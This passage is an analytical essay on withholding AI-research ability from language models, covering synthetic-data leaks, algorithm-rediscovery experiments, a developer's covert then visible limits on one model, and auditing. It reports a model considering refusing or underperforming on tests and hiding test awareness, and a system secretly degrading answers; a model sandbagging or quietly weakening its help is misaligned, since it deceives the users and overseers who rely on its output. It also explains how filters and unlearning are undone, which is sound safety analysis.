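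The plan saves money mainly because both versions share pretraining, the expensive part of training. In the example above, the specialist version adds $3 million to a $300 million pretraining bill, plus the cost of a second round of assistant training. Pretraining two separate models would cost $600 million. The plan also weakens the objection that filtering deprives legitimate users of knowledge, because the developer can restore that knowledge for anyone it trusts.

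Keeping the ability in a separate, specialised version suits biology better than machine learning, because the developer's own researchers would be the first to use a version that specialises in AI research. The plan could still be worthwhile if the worry is that outsiders will build dangerous models, but it would not slow the developer's own research.

The split also creates a second set of weights to guard. Anyone who stole the specialist version would have the withheld knowledge without having to retrain a model.

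### Learning from an unrestricted model

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. They might have a model rewrite web pages as clear explanations, solve a million exercises or record how it repaired a program. In *mini-coder*, a coding model with 30 billion parameters produced all 400,000 repair records, and a 4-billion-parameter student trained on them matched the far larger gpt-oss-120b on one version of the repair test. If a developer filters only human text, and the model that writes the synthetic text was trained on unfiltered text, the synthetic text can reintroduce machine learning knowledge.

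In the worked example, the filter missed 5 billion tokens of machine learning text. If the developer then adds a trillion tokens of synthetic text, 1% of which concerns machine learning, the corpus gains another 10 billion such tokens, tripling the total to 15 billion. The synthetic tokens may well also be more instructive, because a model can write them as well-organized lessons. Running the same filter over the new text would cut the 10 billion to 500 million.

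Filtering the data again won't catch everything. The record of an agent tuning a database, for example, can teach experimental skill without mentioning neural networks. An unrestricted model can also influence a student model without writing any of its training text, by choosing which of the student's answers to reward.

The talkie project ran into several of these leaks, even though its main aim was to keep modern knowledge out. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for transcribing old pages tended to insert modern facts. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during later training, then trained talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in the list format of internet articles. Willison (2026), a software developer interested in models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright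 text, thinks talkie's base model meets that standard but the chat version doesn't quite, because modern models helped train it.

The leaks differ greatly in how much information they can carry. If a judge picks the better of two answers, each choice conveys at most one bit, so a hundred thousand choices convey at most 12.5 kilobytes, about the size of a 2,000-word text file. That is enough to change a model's manner or make it use an existing skill more often, but too little to contain a textbook. Written text has no such limit, so a developer should worry about synthetic documents and agent records before judges.

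The ability might also return less visibly, through subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a preference from a teacher's output even when the output seems unrelated to that preference. EleutherAI, a research group, finds that this can happen even between models that differ in size, architecture and training corpus. A preference is much simpler than the ability to design an experiment, and EleutherAI's result does not show that models can pass on research skill this way. But it suggests that checking synthetic text for forbidden subjects cannot guarantee that a student learns nothing else from it.

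The cleanest solution is to let only restricted models write and judge the training data. Levine and colleagues hope to use their vintage models as judges once those models are good enough. This approach rules out the best available teacher model, so a developer that wanted to withhold machine learning would have to accept somewhat worse training data for every subject, at least until it had a strong filtered model to use instead.

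Synthetic data can also undo the effect of excluding machine learning tasks from training if it includes records of another model practicing them. It is less likely to undo unlearning if the developer does the unlearning last, but any later update that uses unfiltered synthetic text could bring the knowledge back.

### Working the ideas out again

A model with no access to the missing material might reinvent it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this with 20 standard computer science algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network and Strassen's fast way of multiplying matrices. Their experiment resembles the one Yang proposed, except that they suppressed only the algorithm and left the ideas that lead to it.

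They used reinforcement learning to make a model forget one algorithm at a time. They rewarded answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. Afterwards, the models revealed nothing on at least 90% of test questions about the algorithms they were trained to forget. They then gave each model a programming problem that it could solve fast enough only with the missing algorithm or an equally good one. The model could run code, and a second copy of it commented on failed solutions. The table shows the average success rate over all 20 algorithms.

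| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion), reasoning version | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion), standard version | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 (12 billion) | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without a hint, the models between them rediscovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, all of them among the 12 that a programming site rates as fairly easy. None rediscovered any of the six that the site rates as harder. With a step-by-step explanation in the prompt, both reasoning models solved every problem at least once, and Gemma went from never finding Strassen's method to using it successfully 88% of the time. Unlearning therefore gave almost no protection against a user who could describe the method in plain words.

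The failures without hints are less reassuring than they look. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm. If a model could find an algorithm once in 100 attempts, it would still fail in all 128 with probability

0.99¹²⁸ = 0.28

A laboratory could make thousands of attempts when a computer can check the answers. The models tested were also small, and a frontier model would probably rediscover more. But unlearning is rarely complete, so the models may have remembered some of the algorithms they seemed to rediscover. Preventing the models from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, cut their success rate by 19% to 39%, which suggests that they rely a good deal on recognising familiar problems. Yang expected even a small pilot of this kind to be decisive either way, but this one isn't, because weak models could explain the failures and leftover knowledge could explain the successes.

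The problems also included the fact that a solution existed and the speed it had to reach. Scientists at the frontier don't get this large hint, since they don't know whether the method they are looking for exists. But withheld methods are already known, so someone who knows them can give the model the same hint. For example, a researcher could tell the model that some rule for updating weights halves the training time on a given network, and have it search for the rule.

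Rediscovery works against all three measures, but it takes the most compute per idea. It is also unnecessary for most purposes, because people have already published the ideas.

### Who can use which route

Three parties might want to restore the ability: an outsider who uses a hosted model over the internet, someone who has downloaded a model's weights, and the developer.

| Route | Outside user of a hosted model | Holder of open weights | Developer |
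|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Yes, unless the developer screens requests | Yes | Yes |
| Further training | Only if the developer sells it as a service | Yes, with public material and a limited budget | Yes, with the withheld text already collected |
| Synthetic data | Only through the same service | Yes, written by another open-weight model | Yes, written by its own strongest models |
| Rediscovery | Yes, paying for every attempt | Yes, with few chips for experiments | Yes, with chips to test many ideas |

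Outside users have the fewest ways to restore the withheld ability. The developer holds the weights, can monitor conversations, and can refuse to train a customer's copy on machine learning papers. It can also train the model to decline requests about the withheld subject. Rathi and Radford found that this refusal training generalised better in models trained with token filtering than in an unfiltered one. Users can still give the model material to read in a conversation, which may be enough if their aims are modest.

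A developer that releases a model's weights can't monitor how people use the model or take it back. O'Brien, who worries that the *Deep Ignorance* paper made filtering look too good, now argues that filtering is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because an attacker can retrain them or supply the missing text. Computing power is the main limit on such an attacker. On eight chips, assuming the model fits on them, the 3,000 chip-hours in the example would take about 16 days, and the full million chip-hours would take 14 years. Restoring a filtered model makes sense mainly when it is much better than any unrestricted open-weight model, because most people would otherwise use the unrestricted one.

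The developer could reverse the measure more easily than anyone else. Filtering a corpus requires finding the machine learning text, so the developer ends up with a sorted collection of what the model is missing. It also has private records of its own experiments, engineers who know what good research looks like, and probably an earlier unrestricted model that could write training material. With 100,000 chips, the million chip-hours of retraining would take ten hours. Repeating the later stages of training would take longer, but the developer would already know how to do it.

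Withholding would still limit a model's research ability inside a company that could undo it, as long as the company's leaders wanted the limit. A filtered model could not learn to do AI research through ordinary use, so someone would have to decide to retrain it or give it the papers. But the leaders could change their minds, and a rival's new model could be reason enough to do so.

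## Who would withhold, who could check, and the alternative of limiting help

No developer appears to have announced that it withholds machine learning research from its models. The closest case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic left the model's AI research ability in place but restricted how customers could use it.

### A safeguard against building rival models

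Fable 5 has the same weights as another product, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra safeguards. Most of the extra safeguards concern computer attacks, biology and chemistry, but one covers "frontier LLM [large language model] development". Anthropic's examples are building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure that spreads a training run over many machines, and designing accelerators. This safeguard therefore covers something close to the narrow definition of machine learning research material.

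Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. It was particularly concerned that Claude would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but those terms do little to restrain customers willing to break them.

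In the original plan, users would not have known when the safeguard was active. Fable 5 would have kept answering, only less well. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage, which lists three possible methods. With prompt modification, the company changes the text that the model receives. With a steering vector, it replaces *h*(*x*), the model's internal representation of a request *x*, with

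*h*(*x*) + *c* × *v*

where *v* is a direction that the company has linked to some behaviour and *c* sets the strength. The last method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest alone. A company could switch such weights on for one request and off for the next, which would work much like temporary unlearning.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). That could still be a large share of some customers' requests. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each used Claude as much as the average customer, the limits would affect 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If each used it ten times as much, the figure would be 3%.

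### From hidden limits to visible ones

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers began to object within hours of the release. Much of the anger was about the secrecy, because someone who got a poor answer about a training pipeline could not tell whether the model had reached its limits or the company had weakened it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called a model that gets worse without notifying the user "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic had not sent these requests to a weaker model, as it already did for biology and computer security. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that the policy would stop academics from benchmarking the model or using it for AI research in the public interest.

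Hiding a limit makes it harder to get around. People who try to get around a filter usually send many versions of a request and keep the ones that get through. They can see immediately when a version is visibly blocked, but a slightly worse answer is much harder to recognise as a failure. The same advantage applies to requests about weapons and computer attacks, yet Anthropic had chosen visible limits for those. Secrecy also makes a filter harder to improve, because users can't report mistakes they don't know about.

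Late on June 10, Anthropic apologised for getting the balance wrong and said that flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In the company's apps, a notice names the model that answered. Programs that call the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. A more sympathetic review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to want others to build frontier models with its best one, even if some are commercial. It treats the secrecy as a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours.

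The company warned that visible limits might come with more false positives while it refined its classifiers. It had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. A writer for Understanding AI triggered a downgrade by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" The biology filter was presumably responsible, but it is just as hard to avoid false positives in a classifier for AI development.

A filter that affects little traffic can still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is genuine frontier development, and that the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.02% of everything else. In a million requests, it flags 95 genuine cases and about 200 harmless ones. Those flags are about 0.03% of traffic, the same as Anthropic's estimate, and about two thirds of them are mistakes.

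The current rule is on Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. It applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and flagged requests about AI development now go to Opus 5. Examples include distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, and kernels for "certain non-standard chips". That wording seems to leave out most ordinary GPU programming, such as the blur kernel. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless question could trigger a block if the project folder contains code for a large training run.

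Customers pay for requests blocked under the AI development, biology and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) categories, even when the model has produced no output. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't give the rates, so outsiders can't tell how many of the customers who pay are doing ordinary work.

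### Whose research the limits slow

Making the limits visible did not address the objection that Anthropic was deciding who could use a frontier model for AI research. Lambert sees researchers outside the leading companies as crucial to keeping the technology safe, and some of their work looks just like the work that the safeguard targets. For example, Tice and colleagues had to pretrain a model to test whether stories about hostile machines make a model behave worse. A classifier that detects pretraining pipelines can't easily distinguish that project from a small company's attempt at a commercial model. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, worried about the effect on people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

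A single flag now does fairly little harm, because the user still gets an answer from a good model. The effect on the balance of power may matter more. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the hidden limits strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, thought that Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. In a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, Howard proposed that, to slow recursive self-improvement, the laboratory with the best model must not use it for frontier AI work, but everyone else may. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing and no company could build a dangerous lead. Howard would rather open this research to more people than slow it, but thought that a company that does want to slow it, and has the best model, should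 restrict itself first.

The rule would probably not stop the frontier from advancing. A laboratory in second place could use the best model to overtake the company that built it, and a third could then overtake the second. The first company's staff could keep working with older models. Progress might be slower, and the lead would change more often.

Howard was right about the safeguard, though, because it did nothing to slow Anthropic's own work. Anthropic says it used Mythos 5 extensively inside the company before the release. A delayed public release can likewise leave the developer using an ability that others lack, and AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such a delay unless the developer also delays development and its own internal use.

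### Limiting help compared with withholding

A classifier can be more precise than a filter on training data because it evaluates one request at a time. It can block a plan for a 10,000-chip training run and still let the model use parallel computing methods to speed up a weather forecast. Withholding training data about those methods would make the model worse at both. A classifier's mistakes also do less damage, since a wrongly flagged user gets a weaker model for one conversation, while knowledge wrongly filtered out of the training data is missing in every conversation.

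Limits on use are also easier to change than a pretraining filter. Anthropic replaced its hidden limits with visible ones within days. A developer that regretted a filter would have to train the model again on the data it had removed, which cost $3 million in the earlier example. However, a limit that managers can lift in an afternoon gives people outside the company little assurance.

| | Limiting help | Withholding |
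|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs | A weaker answer, or none | Missing knowledge for every user |
| The developer can undo it by | Changing a classifier | Further training, or giving the model the papers |
| Effect on the developer's own staff | None, if they use the model without the safeguard | Same as for customers, unless they have another version |
| Effect if someone steals the weights | None | The thief has to restore the ability |
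| Effect on open-weight models | Almost none | Lasts until someone retrains the model or supplies the material |

Withholding has a clear advantage over limiting help inside the company and in open-weight releases, where people can run the model without the classifiers. But a company has strong reasons not to restrict its own research, and holders of open weights can retrain the model. For a hosted model whose developer only wants to stop outsiders from building rivals, limiting help is usually the better choice.

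### What a developer would give up

A developer that withholds AI research ability from its own staff bears most of the disadvantage itself, while any reduction in risk benefits everyone. Suppose a leading laboratory and its closest rival both make two units of progress a month, and the leader is three months, or six units, ahead. If withholding lowers the leader's pace to 1.5 units a month, the gap shrinks by half a unit a month and disappears after a year. The rival then takes the lead, and the frontier again advances at two units a month.

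Three months is a realistic lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which discusses the trade-off from the point of view of Anthropic's chief executive, says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic's scaling policy now lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, because one developer can achieve only so much alone. Withholding would be a similar commitment, and probably harder to keep, since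 staff would notice the missing help every day.

Withholding data and tasks would also hinder safety work, since much of it is machine learning research. A company could keep an unrestricted model for its safety team, but it would then need rules about who may use the model and for what, which amounts to limiting help inside the company.

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Such pressure might work for a safeguard that is easy to adopt and visible to outsiders. It seems less likely to work for withholding, which would slow down every company that copied it and which applicants couldn't verify.

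The developers with the best reasons to withhold may be those that lose little by it, such as a company that keeps a specialist version of its model for its own staff. A law could spread the disadvantage more evenly, but only if it applied to every serious competitor. Amodei argues that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The same argument applies to any withholding rule that covered only one country.

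### Anthropic's fourteen-day wait

In the same essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced a limit that does apply to Anthropic's own staff. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

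Anthropic's position had changed a good deal since the summer. In its June system card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Constantin notes that the wait came a few weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

Amodei would like the law to require a wait longer than Anthropic's 14 days, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to investors and competition. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of Claude, the waits will have delayed this by only 6 × 14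 = 84 days. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

Even 84 days may be too generous, since Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the wait. Staff can still use the previous model. If a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days delays the work by

*w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

With *k* = 2, a 14-day wait delays the research by seven days. If the new model is only 20% faster, the delay is a little over two days. The table applies this calculation to a research programme that would take 240 days with the old model and 120 with the new one. The last row assumes withholding removes half of the new model's extra speed, making it 1.5 times as fast as the old one.

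| Measure | Days to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | – |
| 14-day wait | 127 | 7 |
| 60-day wait | 150 | 30 |
| 90-day wait | 165 | 45 |
| Withholding | 160 | 40 |

Waiting causes a delay of at most the length of the wait, however fast the new model is, while the delay from withholding grows with the length of the programme as long as the company does not restore the ability. All these figures leave out the time experiments take on scarce chips, and including it would shrink the differences.

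Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. This delay probably slows the company more than the 14-day wait does, although research can continue in the meantime.

Making staff wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research has practical advantages over withholding. The model keeps its abilities, safety researchers can use all of them immediately, and nobody has to sort trillions of tokens. The company still has to decide which work counts as capabilities research, and some work will serve both safety and capabilities. For example, a faster way to run training jobs helps both the team that makes models safer and the team that makes them more capable. The rule also has to cover unfinished snapshots, or staff could start using a nearly complete model before the 14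 days begin.

### Records of what went into a model

A government that required withholding would want evidence that companies had complied, and rival companies that agreed to withhold would want evidence about each other. Public documents currently provide very little. Anthropic describes Fable 5's training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, which it cleaned and filtered with methods that include classification. That description would fit a corpus with no machine learning papers as well as one with every paper the company could find.

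European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary could expose an obvious breach, such as a large archive of machine learning papers among the main sources, but it could not show that the many other websites in a corpus contained no tutorials or training code. The developer also writes the summary. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei acknowledged this problem with Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

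Anthropic says site owners can easily tell when its crawler has visited, so an archive could check its own logs. But even if the archive found no visits, Anthropic might still have got the same papers from someone else's copy of the web.

An auditor with access to the corpus could read a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the documents belongs to the forget domain, a sample of *n* documents misses all of them with probability

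(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is the share of documents that are about machine learning, the auditor needs a random sample of about 3 ÷ *p* documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If *p* is 0.05%, roughly what the imaginary filter would leave behind, 6,000 documents are enough. But if the developer has hidden one textbook among 10 billion documents, the auditor would have to read 9.5 billion of them. A classifier could scan the whole corpus, although it would make the same kinds of mistakes as the filter. Neither method helps if the developer keeps a second dataset that it doesn't show to the auditor.

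### Why absence is harder to prove than use

Cryptography can stop a developer from quietly changing its records. Before training, the developer computes a hash of each document, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It then hashes these strings in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string represents the entire corpus, and publishes that final string. Later, it can prove that a particular document was among 10 billion by revealing the document and about 34 hashes, one for each level of pairing.

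It is much harder to prove that something was not in the corpus. If the hashes are in numerical order, the company can show that a particular document's hash is missing, but a copy with one extra comma would have a different hash. The rule covers a whole subject, which people can explain in endless ways, so no list of missing hashes can show that the corpus leaves it out.

The auditor also has to check that the finished weights were trained on the corpus alone. The developer can save the weights at regular intervals and let the auditor repeat randomly chosen segments of the training run. Suppose there are 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 50, which takes 5% of the original compute. If the developer secretly used machine learning papers in ten segments, the auditor will miss all ten about 60% of the time. Even if the developer was honest, a repeated segment may not match the original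 exactly, because of small rounding differences between chips. A developer could in principle prove that it followed the recorded procedure without revealing its data, but such proofs currently take far too much computing for a frontier training run.

Even a perfect audit of pretraining would not cover later training, which could add withheld text using little compute. In the earlier example, training on 300 million tokens of withheld text took 3,000 chip-hours, or 0.003% of the pretraining compute. An auditor would have to check that the developer was still running the weights from the audited run, and inspect every later update. If the developer used synthetic data, the auditor would also want to know what the model that generated it had learned.

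Statistical tests on a finished model have the same imbalance, because they can show that the model was trained on a paper but can't show that it wasn't, however many tests fail. For example, a conference could print a different random ten-digit number in each of its papers. A model would have a one in ten billion chance of guessing a given number, so if it can complete one from the preceding sentence, it was almost certainly trained on that paper or a copy. If it can't, it may have been trained on the paper once without memorising the number, or it may have learned the same ideas from a summary.

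Practice tasks are easier to audit than text. A developer may have thousands of tasks, compared with billions of documents, and each task has a program that calculates the score. An auditor applying the rule suggested earlier could read those programs and look for any that reward the quality or training speed of a model the agent has trained. The auditor would still need proof that the developer had disclosed every task, and the developer's records of chip use might help provide it.

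### Testing the ability itself

An outsider could test whether the model can do AI research instead of checking its training data. This measures the ability the policy is meant to limit, and it would detect that ability even if the model had learned it from unexpected sources. But a model might fail on purpose, or its developer might have trained it to fail.

There are already mild signs that a model might choose to withhold help. When Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5 without the usual training against harmful requests, the model considered refusing or underperforming in a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions. It also found that Mythos 5 was aware of being tested a substantial share of the time, and that the model's written reasoning did not always show this.

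A model that deliberately does badly on a multiple-choice test can reveal this by scoring below chance. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing should get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of about 6. A score of 30 would be more than three standard deviations below that, which suggests that the model recognised correct answers and avoided them. A model that deliberately guessed at random would not show this pattern.

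A better check is to retrain a copy of the model briefly on the missing material, as in tests of unlearning, and compare it with a model known never to have been trained on that material. For a closed model, this requires the developer's permission and a secure place to run the training.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some. Parekh compares these evaluators to bank supervisors and reports that, under Amodei's proposals, government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Anthropic's framework for legislation would require the largest developers to test for risks from automated research, show how they had reduced them, and answer to a government agency with power to act. A developer might present withholding as one way it had reduced these risks, and the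 evaluators could then interview its engineers, inspect the data and run the retraining test.

Checkers could confirm a 14-day wait with two weeks of access logs. To confirm that a model still lacked the withheld ability, they would have to follow every later training run for as long as the company used the model, and make sure that no unrestricted version was doing the research instead.
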